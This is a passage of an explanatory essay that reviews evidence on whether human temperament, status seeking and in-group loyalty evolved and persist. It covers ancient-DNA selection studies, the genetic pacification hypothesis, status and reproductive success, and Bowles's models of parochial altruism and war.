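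A shift in a score also predicts a smaller shift in the trait. If a score accounts for 10 per cent of the differences among people today, a shift of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a shift of only about 0.23 standard deviations in the trait. Variants the score misses may have changed in frequency too, so the full genetic change could be larger. And the prediction assumes that the variants had the same effects on Neolithic farmers as on modern Europeans, which is very uncertain for behaviour.

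Migration can also distort scores badly. Without correction for population structure, the ancient score for height seemed to have changed beyond reasonable doubt. After the correction, chance could easily account for what remained. To test whether the schooling result had the same problem, Akbari and colleagues recalculated it with weights from East Asians, whose population history could not have produced the same bias, and found the trend again. They also used family studies, which separate the effect of a person's own genes from that of the home their parents made. The result pointed in the same direction but was much weaker, partly because these studies are small. There is therefore fairly good evidence that selection acted on something, but only poor evidence of what that was.

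The main text of the paper reports no result for aggression, risk-taking or self-control. The closest single trait is smoking, since people who smoke tend to be more impulsive, but a score for smoking also reflects how people respond to nicotine, and Europeans had no tobacco until the sixteenth century. The team also split the schooling score into a part that overlaps with intelligence-test performance and a non-cognitive part, which covers whatever else keeps people in school and may include patience and persistence. Both parts had risen, and the team could not tell which had risen more. This could offer some support for the idea that farming and village life favoured patient people, but it falls well short of showing that people became better at restraining themselves.

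The results weaken one defence of step 2, Tooby and Cosmides' expectation that the strength of a mental trait shifts only slowly and in stable conditions. In West Eurasia, brain-related scores moved by more than half a standard deviation during 10,000 years of upheaval. This does not affect their main claim, since no new mental mechanism appeared, but a shortage of time is no longer a good reason to assume that temperament stayed the same.

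Selection has sometimes changed direction. A variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to about 3 per cent. In Iceland over the last century, selection lowered the schooling score that had risen over the longer period. If selection had acted on this many variants at a steady strength for tens of thousands of years, populations would now differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at only a handful. Akbari and colleagues think the most likely reason is that selection pressures changed over time. They also suggest that selection became more intense after farming began. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks, who had argued for such an acceleration almost twenty years earlier, welcomes the study as confirmation. Selection may have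 both changed over time and intensified. If selection on temperament also reversed, even strong selection could have left little lasting change.

This argument uses "human nature" to mean what all known societies share, but most of this evidence comes from one part of the world. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. They found 31 strong signals of selection: 24 in Europe, four in East Asia, three in the Americas, and none in South Asia or Africa. The method is weakest in Africa, so the lack of signals there does not mean that evolution stopped. Even in Europe, it would miss about half of the variants with an advantage of 2 per cent. Many signals recurred in more than one region, including variants that affect how people process alcohol and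 the fats in plant-heavy diets, probably because farming posed similar problems in different places.

Colbran and colleagues also tested 33 complex traits, and their clearest results concern the body. They found that selection has kept women's waist-to-hip ratio near a middle value in all the populations they studied, and has acted directionally on pigmentation and immune traits. They report no comparable shift in temperament. Ancient DNA has not yet provided evidence that the growth of villages and states made people calmer everywhere.

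### Executions and the fall in homicide

The most specific claim about recent change in temperament concerns early modern Europe. English homicide fell about tenfold between 1500 and 1750, from 20–40 killings a year per 100,000 people to 2–4. In 2015 the anthropologists Peter Frost and Henry Harpending proposed that part of this fall was genetic, a process they called genetic pacification. By their figures, which the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes in Marginal Revolution's *Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day* (2015), courts executed between 0.5 and 1 per cent of men in each generation, and about as many offenders died at the scene of the crime or in prison before trial. If these men were the most violent 1 to 2 per cent, and if violence is partly heritable, the next generation would have been slightly less violent.

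Frost and Harpending assume that the propensity to kill follows a bell curve, and that only people beyond a certain point on it kill. That point lies 3.43 standard deviations above the average if 30 people in 100,000 are past it, and 4.01 above if only 3 are. On these assumptions, a tenfold fall in the share of people past that point requires the whole curve to shift down by 0.58 standard deviations.

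Removing the top 2 per cent of men lowers the average among men by about 0.05 standard deviations. Women were a small minority of those executed, and children get half their genes from their mothers, so the average parent is only about 0.025 below the old average. At a heritability of 0.5, which Harpending assumed, the next generation's average falls by about 0.012. Over the ten generations between 1500 and 1750, the total is about 0.12 standard deviations, a fifth of what the fall in homicide requires. By itself this would have cut homicide from 30 per 100,000 to about 19.

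Frost and Harpending also concluded that executions were not enough, but they found a smaller gap. They put the selection from executions at 0.027 to 0.049 standard deviations per generation, without halving it to account for the mothers, and compared it with a requirement of 0.08. In *Quantitative Genetics*, a set of lecture slides, Harpending gets the same 0.08 from a longer fall, from 50 killings per 100,000 to 0.5 over 800 years, which he equates to 1.3 standard deviations. He seems to have made a slip, because 1.3 is correct for rates per 10,000. For rates per 100,000, the shift is 1.1 and the requirement about 0.07. In a 2012 passage that Frost quotes on his blog, Evo and Proud, Harpending wrote that selection of 0.07 would occur if the most homicidal 1.5 per cent of the population failed to reproduce. But that would give only about 0.04. Reaching 0.07 would require about 3 per cent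 of both sexes, or nearly 7 per cent of men, to have no children.

Several other assumptions favour the hypothesis. Tabarrok objects that the model treats executed criminals as childless, which is unlikely, especially if criminals had more children than other people. English courts also hanged many more thieves than killers, so the men they removed were not simply the most violent. The model also treats the yearly homicide rate as the share of people who are killers. Most killers kill once, so the share who ever kill is much larger than the share who kill in a given year. At 30 killings a year per 100,000 people, about 1.8 per cent of men would kill someone in 30 years of adult life. Cutting that share tenfold takes a shift of about 0.8 standard deviations instead of 0.58. Harpending thought heritability might be as high as 0.8, which would help his case, but it would raise the contribution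 of executions only from 0.12 to 0.2.

Weight and Harpending (2016), in *Some Uses of Models of Quantitative Genetic Selection in Social Science*, make a more modest case. They calculate that a fall from 40 killings per 100,000 people in 1300 to 1 in 1900 would require a shift of 0.9 standard deviations over 24 generations, equivalent to a change in average height of about 6.5 centimetres in 600 years. They consider a genetic change of this size plausible, but explicitly do not claim that genes account for most of the decline. They were right to be careful, because better living conditions have raised average height without selection, and a change slow enough for selection to have caused it may still have had other causes.

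The same formula can also show that a difference is too large to be genetic. Weight and Harpending apply it to a personality test taken by 25 young Amish men and 25 of their non-Amish neighbours in one Indiana county. Few outsiders join the Amish religious community, and about a tenth of its young people leave. If those who leave are the least suited to Amish life, and suitability has a heritability of 0.5, the community should become more "Amish" by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in ten generations. The two groups differed by more than two standard deviations, and the Amish have not been in America long enough for selection to produce such a gap. Weight and Harpending conclude that most of it comes from upbringing and other social influences.

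Selection might also have reduced violence by favouring patience, since impulsive people give less weight to the consequences of what they do. Nautilus' *Is Violence Declining Because We're Evolving More Patience* describes a 2014 study of adolescent twins in which Andrey Anokhin and his colleagues found that the tendency to discount delayed consequences is partly heritable. Selection can only act on heritable traits, but nearly all behavioural traits are partly heritable, so this finding does little to show that patience increased.

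In principle, DNA from English graves could test genetic pacification directly, but researchers would need a reliable polygenic score for violence and large samples from before 1500 and after 1750. The study of West Eurasia was designed to detect trends that last for thousands of years, not changes this brief. The dates of ancient skeletons can also be wrong by 10 to 20 generations, as long as the whole period of the executions.

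Even a successful test of genetic pacification would leave out much of the violence that matters for the argument about power, because the homicide figures that Weight and Harpending use exclude deaths in war. Such pacification would mean that Englishmen became less likely to kill one another in private quarrels during centuries when their government was hanging criminals at home and sending armies and fleets to fight abroad.

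## Status seeking and competition for resources

There is no genetic score for ambition, so evidence on whether people have become less eager for status and resources since prehistory has to come from their behaviour. How people compete matters as much as whether they still do, because a person can gain status by terrorising others or by curing their illnesses.

### Dominance and prestige

Dominance is rank gained through fear and force, and prestige is rank that others freely give for skill or generosity. Natural selection would favour seeking dominance because an animal that expects to lose a fight gives way, so a feared rival gets the food or the mate without fighting each time. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain prestige through learning. People depend on skills that take years to acquire, and a novice does better by copying the best hunter rather than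 an average one. The best hunter has little reason to let novices watch, so they offer deference and favours in return. Selection could then favour both the urge to defer to skilled people and the urge to become someone others defer to.

Fighting ability and prestige both seem to help men reproduce among the Tsimane, who hunt and grow crops in Amazonian Bolivia. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of long-running fieldwork there, men who could win fights had more children within marriage than other men of their age. Prestigious men also had more children, and fewer of those children died.

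Psychologists disagree about whether people grant status to those they fear. Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, distinguish theories in which status goes to the competent, to those who would win a conflict, or to both. A recent field experiment suggests that dominance has both benefits and drawbacks. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, asked 496 people in four rural Colombian communities which of their neighbours were prestigious and which were dominant. The villagers then played games in which they could give money to particular neighbours, take money from them, or pay to reduce what they had. Nobody learned who had given to them, taken from them or punished them. Prestigious people received more gifts and suffered less theft and punishment. Dominant people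 also received more gifts and had more friends, but others feared and distrusted them, took from them more often and paid to punish them.

Anonymity protected the punishers from revenge, but villagers could not count on anonymity in ordinary life. Redhead and colleagues point out that when a dominant person holds institutional power, reducing that person's power may be slow, damaging or impossible. So the check that makes bullying a poor strategy in a village weakens as the bully gains power.

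Prestige can also concentrate influence without bullying. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) put 800 online participants into groups of ten and asked them to judge whether there were more blue or yellow dots. In 40 of the 50 rounds, each person also chose a group member to copy, after seeing how often the others had copied each member and how accurate each had recently been. Influence soon became very unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.47 on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has it all.

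When participants saw only one round of each member's accuracy, they gave reputation more than three times the weight of accuracy, although reputation was at most weakly related to skill. The participants were judging dots for small payments, but the result suggests that followers can give someone great influence for poor reasons, without any coercion.

### Whether the desire for status is fundamental

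The most thorough test of the desire for status is Anderson, Hildreth and Howland's 2015 review, *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, which covers research from psychology, economics, sociology and other fields. They define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, which makes it the same as prestige. They left out studies of dominance, and say that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear.

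In their account, a motive is fundamental only if it meets four criteria:

- satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, beyond a passing mood;
- it drives many kinds of behaviour in many settings;
- it is not a by-product of some other motive;
- it operates in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

They drew nine predictions from these criteria and concluded that the evidence supported them.

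In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier, with an average standardised effect of 0.45, which is large for this kind of research. When business students moved from their class to a job, their happiness rose or fell with their status. Seven in ten of 1,500 office workers said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. In a pooled analysis of 208 stress experiments, the stress hormone cortisol rose more than three times as much when others were judging a person's performance as when nobody was.

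Anderson and colleagues argue that people don't seek status only in order to be liked. They report that status still predicted well-being in every study that took account of how accepted people felt. People also give up chances to be liked for the sake of status. For instance, they avoid asking for help, although asking can make others like them more.

The evidence that the desire for status is universal is thinner, as the reviewers acknowledge. It comes mainly from a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which those who felt respected were happier in every region. But the survey asked whether people were treated with respect and felt proud of something, which is different from wanting to outrank others, since everyone in a village can be treated with respect at once. In one study, 55 per cent of people wanted to be at or near the top of the groups they actually belonged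 to, so many did not. Anderson and colleagues explain that people choose a lower place when they think the group expects it of them. That may be so, but the argument about power holds as long as there are enough ambitious people to fill positions of power.

The review by Anderson and colleagues also does not establish that the desire for status evolved. They note that high rank brings so many rewards in every known society that people would learn to want it even without an evolved motive.

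Some evidence suggests that prosperity will not reduce the desire for status. People often prefer earning more than others to earning more in absolute terms, and they care more about their relative position in income than in holidays or safety. Even if economic growth makes everyone richer, they cannot all have above-average incomes. Gaining status may not satisfy the desire either. Students whose dormitory mates respected them showed a larger stress response when an audience judged them, and people randomly told that they were highly esteemed became more concerned about whether a negotiating partner respected them.

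### Status and children

If selection built the desire for status, high-status people should have left more descendants in societies without modern contraception. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 results from 46 studies to test this in men. The studies measured status by strength or skill in war, hunting ability, wealth or political influence. They measured reproduction by births, surviving children, child deaths, number of partners, or the age and fertility of wives.

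The overall correlation was 0.19 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.31), which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences among men. The correlation hardly depended on how men gained their status, and it was nearly the same for foragers (0.18), people who tended gardens (0.17) and plough farmers (0.18). It was higher for herders, at 0.29, but that figure came from only 15 results.

Evidence from recent foragers counts against the idea that status brought little benefit until people began farming. If that idea were true, the drive for status might be only a few hundred generations old. However, some of these foragers may live more equally than their Pleistocene ancestors did because farmers have pushed them onto poor land.

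The marriage system made the clearest difference. The correlation between status and surviving children was about 0.30 where men could have several wives and about 0.19 where marriage was monogamous. The link is much stronger in most male primates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi give a transformed value of 0.80 for rank and mating success, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66.

A correlation of 0.19 between men's status and their number of surviving children would mean strong selection if the traits that earned status were heritable. Suppose the standard deviation of men's number of surviving children is 70 per cent of the average. Fathers, weighted by how many children they have, would then be 0.13 standard deviations above the average man in status. Halving this, because children get only half their genes from their fathers, and applying a heritability of 0.4 gives a rise of about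 0.027 standard deviations per generation, or a full standard deviation in less than a thousand years. If that had gone on for 12,000 generations, people would be unrecognisable, so much of the link must come from things that do not accumulate in the genes, such as luck, inherited wealth, or talents that one generation admired and the next did not.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that warriors had more surviving children than other men among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, but not among the Waorani, who lived in a similar way. In modern industrial societies, richer men still have slightly more children, largely because poorer men are more likely to have none. High rank now brings a smaller reproductive advantage, but people still seek it, as one would expect if the drive evolved under past conditions or if people learn to seek rank for its other rewards.

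### What makes a resource worth fighting over

Hungry people compete for food even when no one admires them for getting it, so status seeking cannot fully explain competition for resources. A resource is worth fighting over when a group gains more from it than it loses by defending it. It is even more valuable if it can be stored, because its owner can accumulate it, and if parents can leave it to their children.

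A dead giraffe is hardly worth trying to control. Hunters cannot know where the next one will be, and the meat rots, so a man who has eaten his fill loses little by giving the rest away and may gain friends. A herd, an irrigated field or a good salmon stream is much more worth controlling. On the Northwest Coast of North America, large numbers of salmon returned to the same rivers every year. Whoever controlled a fishing site, and had enough people to catch and dry the fish, could feed a household through the winter. The people there lived by fishing, hunting and gathering, yet they had chiefs, elaborate burials and slaves. Elsewhere in western North America, foragers who treated fishing sites as private property were also more likely to let men have several wives. This kind of inequality therefore depends more on wealth that people can own than on farming.

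Nomadic foragers share more, but this doesn't show that they lack the desire to have more than others. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, argue that societies known as egalitarian are unequal in seven areas of life, including leadership, land and reproduction. They think these societies stay fairly equal because most people can protect their own share, standing and freedom, helped by customs such as demanding a share of what others have. After an experiment among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, Dimant and Apicella similarly concluded that pressure from others could maintain widespread food sharing without a private preference for fairness. Even without stored wealth, some men do better than others. *Polygyny without wealth* links having several wives to popularity in a gift-giving game among the BaYaka, foragers of the Congo Basin.

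The evidence that scarcity causes raiding is mixed. In a 1992 comparison of 186 societies, the anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember found that the threat of unpredictable disasters that destroy food predicted how often people went to war, but chronic shortage did not. They suggested that people who fear a future famine fight in advance to build up a reserve. Drought has different effects in different places. In the Marsabit district of northern Kenya, researchers found that cattle raids killed about twice as many people in wet years as in droughts, perhaps because raiders need strong animals and good cover. On the other side of Lake Turkana, others found more violence in dry times.

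Raiding can also bring long-term benefits besides food. Among the Nyangatom, herders of Ethiopia and South Sudan, elders who had been active raiders had more wives and children, probably because captured animals eventually helped them pay for marriages. This motive remains even when everyone has enough to eat.

In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist and historian Laura Betzig compared 104 societies and found that powerful men had far more wives and concubines where rulers could have their subjects killed with impunity. A chronicler of the Inca empire, whom she later quoted, recorded an official allowance of women by rank, from fifty for the greatest lords to three for a man in charge of five others. Nobody knows how closely practice followed the rule, and chroniclers tend to exaggerate the excesses of kings. But similar accounts come from early states that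 had no contact with one another, such as those of Peru and China, so a single tradition of royal conduct cannot explain them.

Despots were a tiny minority, however, so their behavior is weak evidence of what most men did as societies grew richer. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* compares 90 human populations and finds that reproductive inequality among men hardly varies between foragers, herders, farmers and wage earners. Norms that require monogamy, which are very common in farming and wage-earning societies, probably account for part of this. Wealth did not automatically lead to harems, so step 3, the claim that culture has not reliably overridden the drives, needs a qualification. Norms restrained most rich men but were much less effective against rulers who could kill their critics.

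### What earns rank, and whether it can be made safe

The ways people earn rank have changed most. Tsimane men gain prestige from hunting and oratory, and now also from skills that help them deal with markets and towns. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people in the United States sought status by showing competence, while Latin Americans emphasised generosity. Position alone does not always bring respect. Wasiel, Górski and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the connection between position-based power and social status across 70 cultures*, surveyed 18,096 people, many of them students. In East Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, respondents who thought people at the top had more power also thought citizens admired and trusted those people more. The survey found no such link in the West or the post-Soviet countries. Across the whole sample, powerful people earned more respect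 when respondents believed those people acted for the good of others.

The Kwakiutl of Vancouver Island are the classic example of a change in what earns rank. Their chiefs competed by giving away or destroying huge quantities of goods at feasts called potlatches, and the anthropologist Helen Codere argued in *Fighting with Property* (1950) that this rivalry had replaced warfare. Epidemics, trade and colonial gunboats also helped end the wars. But the chiefs still pursued rank as eagerly as before, with much less killing.

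Experiments suggest that the desire for status can encourage both public-spirited and aggressive behaviour. Anderson and colleagues describe studies in which Vladas Griskevicius and his colleagues used a short exercise to make participants think about status. The exercise made participants more inclined to buy environmentally friendly products when shopping in public and, in another study, more likely to say they would retaliate against someone who spilled a drink on them and did not apologise. Priming experiments like these often fail to replicate, but evidence from actual killings supports the link between status and aggression. Margo Wilson and Martin Daly studied homicides in Detroit and found that the typical deadly conflict between men began with something trivial, such as whose turn it was at a pool table, and became a contest over face.

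States compete for prestige too. In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The following year he told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space"; his aim was to reach the Moon before the Soviets. The programme cost about 25 billion dollars and brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, which transformed the study of the Moon. A country that fell behind lost only prestige and money, but the rivalry also encouraged haste. Three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, and a Soviet cosmonaut died three months later in a new spacecraft whose uncrewed tests had all gone wrong.

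Germany was less secure after its naval race with Britain than before it. From 1898 it built a battle fleet that Kaiser Wilhelm II and many of his subjects thought a great power ought to have, though historians dispute how much prestige mattered compared with trade, bargaining power and domestic politics. Britain imported much of its food by sea, so it treated each new German battleship as a threat to its survival. In 1909, after its ministers had argued over whether to build four battleships or six, Britain ordered eight. By then it had also settled its old colonial quarrels with France and Russia.

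Kennedy and Kaiser Wilhelm II both wanted their countries to be admired. Kennedy pursued a Moon landing, while the Kaiser built a battle fleet that could have cut off Britain's food imports. How safe it is to redirect status seeking therefore depends on what people admire, which can change within a generation. Some governments have wanted nuclear weapons partly for prestige.

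## Loyalty to one's own group and hostility to others

Kennedy's Moon programme and the Kaiser's fleet both depended on millions of taxpayers, many of whom cared deeply whether their country came first. Leaders cannot build or use terrible weapons alone, so the argument about power must account for followers as well as ambitious rulers. Step 1 of the argument, the claim that the drives evolved, includes a drive for group advantage. Scientists usually describe this drive as parochial altruism, a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups. The two halves need separate evidence, because people could be devoted to their own group without being hostile to outsiders.

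### How little it takes to make a group

According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how arbitrary differences between groups might lead to favouritism. He planned to start with groups so meaningless that nobody would favour their own, then add features until favouritism appeared. In one experiment, published in 1971, he and his colleagues showed 48 schoolboys in Bristol slides of abstract paintings and asked which ones they liked. They then told each boy privately that he was in the group that preferred Paul Klee or the group that preferred Wassily Kandinsky, but they had assigned the boys at random. Each boy sat alone and divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give any points to himself.

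On one page of the booklet, the options ran from 7 points for a boy in his own group and 1 for a boy in the other, through 13 for each, to 19 for his own and 25 for the other. The boys leaned towards the 7-and-1 end, accepting fewer points for their own side to beat the other, although 19 and 25 would have earned their group the most. A sense of fairness kept many of them near the middle.

Tajfel found favouritism where he had expected none. The boys already knew each other from school, so the labels divided friends. But only pennies were at stake, and the boys could not take anything away from anyone. A boy given a label and a page of numbers may also assume that the experimenter wants him to use the label.

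*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 later experiments in which people could give up something of their own to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with members of their own group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with an insider would be more generous than a random person dealing with an outsider about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if groups made no difference. The favouritism was stronger when both partners knew each other's group than when only one did, which suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to favour them.

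Most of this research came from a few rich countries. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports the same experiment, run online with 18,411 people in 42 countries. In each of 12 decisions, a participant received 10 units of money and could give any number of them to a partner, who had the same choice. The recipient got two units for each one given. Two people who gave everything would each end up with 20 units instead of 10, but either could do better by keeping their own. The partner was sometimes a compatriot, sometimes a foreigner, and sometimes a person of unknown nationality.

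People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries studied, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average gap was 0.22 standard deviations, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. The money was hypothetical for most participants, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers paid some people real money and found no difference in favouritism between real and hypothetical stakes.

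Favouritism was no weaker in countries with a stronger rule of law or a more effective government. This gives some support to step 3, the claim that culture and institutions have not reliably overridden the drives, because good institutions do not seem to remove the preference, though they may stop people acting on it. Favouritism was also just as strong when choices were private as when the researchers promised to publish them under a pseudonym, so a wish to look loyal doesn't explain it. However, Romano and colleagues note that earlier studies of less industrialised societies found larger differences between societies. People who join online survey panels may be more alike across countries than the general populations are.

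### How loyalty and hostility could have spread together

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models how natural selection might have produced parochial altruism, the combination of altruism toward one's own group and hostility toward others, although neither trait is advantageous by itself. In the model, an altruist gives up 0.01 units of payoff to create 0.02 units for the group, which its 26 members share equally. The altruist gets back less than 0.001, and members who contributed nothing receive the same share. Because payoffs determine how many children people have, altruists gradually disappear.

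Hostility also puts a person at a disadvantage. Tolerant people gain 0.001 from each tolerant member of a neighbouring group, through trade or help in hard times, so someone who refuses to deal with a friendly group of 26 loses 0.026. Only people who are both hostile to outsiders and altruistic become fighters. Hostile people who are not altruists give their group no military advantage because they will not risk their lives for it, and altruists who are friendly to outsiders do not fight them.

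If enough members of a group are hostile, its dealings with its neighbours break down, and war is likely when one side has many more fighters than the other. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills some of the losing survivors, and its own children settle the empty land. Fighters still have fewer children than group members who stay at home, but groups with many fighters expand at the expense of groups with few. So hostility causes the wars that allow altruism to spread.

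Choi and Bowles simulated 20 such groups over thousands of generations, with a quarter of each generation moving between groups. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were hostile altruists, and three-quarters of the dealings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, only 4 per cent were hostile altruists, and most people were tolerant and selfish. The population occasionally switched between the two, and the change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations (about 5,000 years).

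The same rules produced both the peaceful and the warlike states, so evolution under these conditions need not have made people warlike. The peaceful people in the simulation were no kinder than the warlike ones, and kept the peace because they gained from trade. Choi and Bowles also say that they have not shown that a warlike genetic predisposition exists, only that one could have evolved this way.

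### How much war the theory needs

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, calculated how costly altruism could be and still spread. He used a simpler model in which altruism does nothing except help a group win wars, and groups that lose die out. If c is the cost of altruism as a share of the altruist's expected number of children, altruism spreads when

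c < 2kλ × [F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

Here k is the chance that a group fights a war to the finish in a generation, and λ measures how strongly the share of altruists in a group affects its chance of winning. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the number of group members in one generation. F matters because wars can favour altruism only if the winners differ genetically from the losers. The term 1/n reflects the altruist's own share in the group's better chance of survival.

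Suppose war causes a tenth of adult deaths. Groups lose half their wars on average, and the losers die, so k must be 0.2. Bowles sets λ at 2, so a side with ten percentage points fewer altruists than the other loses 1.5 times as often. He uses 26 for n and 0.04 for F, a figure from seven Aboriginal groups around Arnhem Land in northern Australia. F/(1 − F) + 1/n is then about 0.08, and multiplying by 2kλ, which is 0.8, gives a limit of 0.064. Altruism could therefore spread even if altruists had 6 per cent fewer children. Without war, a trait that reduced the number of children by only 3 per cent would fall from 90 per cent of the population to 10 per cent in about 150 generations.

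The least certain number is λ, which Bowles says nobody can measure for hunter-gatherers. Lowering λ from 2 to 1 halves the limit.

The numbers for deaths in war also have problems. Bowles collected them from 15 archaeological sources and from eight foraging peoples whom anthropologists had studied, and found an average of 14 per cent of deaths in both sets. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, counted four meaningful errors in the eight rows for living peoples in *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*. His *"Has life gotten better?" supplement* lists them, drawing on corrections by the anthropologist Douglas Fry and the website Our World in Data:

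- Bowles put war deaths among the Ache of Paraguay at 30 per cent, but Paraguayans had shot all of the people he counted, so Karnofsky removes the Ache from the table.
- The figure for the Hiwi of Venezuela and Colombia was 17 per cent, but it included killings by Venezuelans. Without them it drops to 7.2 per cent.
- The figure for the Casiguran Agta of the Philippines used ten killings where the source reported nine.
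- Bowles listed the Tiwi of northern Australia as settled, while Karnofsky believes they were nomadic.

With these corrections, the average for the living peoples falls from 14 to about 11 per cent, which lowers by about a quarter the largest reproductive loss at which altruism could still spread. This does little to weaken the theory, because Bowles's main calculation used only three peoples of the Arnhem Land region, the Murngin, the Tiwi and the Anbara, and the corrections leave their death rates unchanged. Even at the Anbara's rate of 4.5 per cent, altruism could spread if it reduced altruists' reproductive success by up to 2.9 per cent. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war killed only 3.6 per cent of the warlike population per generation.

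A more serious concern is that these peoples may be a poor guide to the Pleistocene. The Tiwi figure seems to come from a single decade in which feuds killed at least 16 men, more than a tenth of those aged 25 to 45. Karnofsky worries that the decade was unusually violent. Thomson and Halstead argue in *Violence Before Agriculture* that the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate for violent deaths in prehistoric societies, 15 per cent, is much too high for people who lived before farming. Bowles argues the opposite in *Lethal Aggression*, a reply to critics, on the grounds that governments had reduced fighting among recent foragers by the time anthropologists counted the dead.

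This dispute matters much less for altruism in battle than for altruism with a fixed cost, such as giving away food. Bowles imagines an altruist who dies in one in five of the wars that the group wins and otherwise fares no worse than anyone else. The cost of this altruism is a fifth of the share of deaths caused by war. If that share is a tenth, the cost is 0.02 and the limit, the highest cost at which altruism could still spread, is 0.064. If it is a hundredth, the cost is 0.002 and the limit 0.0064. Fighting for the group could therefore spread in either case, although with very little war the advantage would be so small that chance could outweigh it. When the cost is fixed, only the limit falls as war becomes rarer. If war caused only 2 per cent of deaths, that kind of altruism could spread only if its cost were below about 0.013.

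Wrangham objects that theories of this kind assume human groups fight one another unusually intensely, although chimpanzees behave similarly. If war were enough to produce altruism, chimpanzees should be about as generous as people. Bowles leaves open whether the same process has worked in other animals. If loyalty and hostility evolved together, living people should also tend to show both. But according to *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* (2020), the evidence for this is mixed in both small-scale and industrial societies.

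### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

Researchers call the two halves of parochial altruism "in-group love" and "out-group hate" (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016, *Parochial Altruism*). Experiments find far more in-group love than out-group hate. To tell the two apart, Romano and colleagues included partners of unknown nationality. If people disliked foreigners, they should have given them less than they gave these partners, but the main pattern was extra generosity towards compatriots. Balliet and colleagues reached the same conclusion from 212 experiments. However, participants in these games could only give more or less, so the games are a poor test of whether people want to do harm.

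In 2008 the psychologist Nir Halevy and his colleagues published a better test. Each participant could keep some money, put it into a fund that helped their own group, or put it into a fund that helped their own group equally and took money from another group. Participants who gave anything put almost all of it into the harmless fund. In a comparison game that offered only the harmful fund, people still contributed to it. Participants did not set out to hurt outsiders, but many were willing to do so to help their own group.

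Dangerous weapons resemble the comparison game in that a government can protect its people with nuclear weapons only by threatening other people. Citizens can support that policy out of loyalty, without hating anyone. So although hatred of outsiders is rarer than loyalty, that gives little reason to expect restraint in the use of new power.

People also fight harder to defend their group than to attack another. In 2016 Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues published experiments in which groups of three attacked other groups of three. Everyone could spend money on fighting, and if the attackers spent more than the defenders, they took whatever the defenders had left. Defenders contributed more, coordinated better and survived about 70 per cent of the attacks. But when group members decided one after another instead of all at once, so that later ones could follow the first, attackers succeeded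 about twice as often. Chains of command serve the same purpose in armies and governments. Both sides in a real conflict can also believe they are defending themselves. In the naval race, the British felt threatened by the German fleet, while many Germans thought it protected their trade.

People can be more generous to compatriots and also compete harder against them. In 2024 Romano, De Dreu and Jörg Gross reported on a game in which people could spend money to take from a partner or protect themselves. Across 51 nations, people spent more on this conflict when the partner was a compatriot rather than a foreigner. They seemed to see compatriots as closer rivals for scarce resources.

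### Who counts as "us"

If evolution had fixed which people count as outsiders, the argument about power would be much stronger. In 2001 Robert Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides tested whether Americans inevitably sort strangers by race. They showed students photographs of young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight, each with a remark he had supposedly made about it. Both teams had black and white members. The students then took a surprise test in which they matched the remarks to the faces. Someone who remembers only that a black player made a remark will tend to attribute it to the wrong black player, so the mistakes show how the students sorted the men.

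The students' memory mistakes followed race more than team when only the remarks showed which team a man belonged to, but team more than race when the men wore team colours. Less than four minutes of exposure weakened a habit that the students had probably had since childhood. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides concluded that people notice race because it often shows who is allied with whom, and that they pay less attention to it when it does not. However, the experiment tested memory rather than conduct, and the habit can return as soon as the team colours come off. Where laws, neighbourhoods and political parties divide people by race, race remains a good guide to alliances, and there is no reason to expect people to stop sorting others by it.

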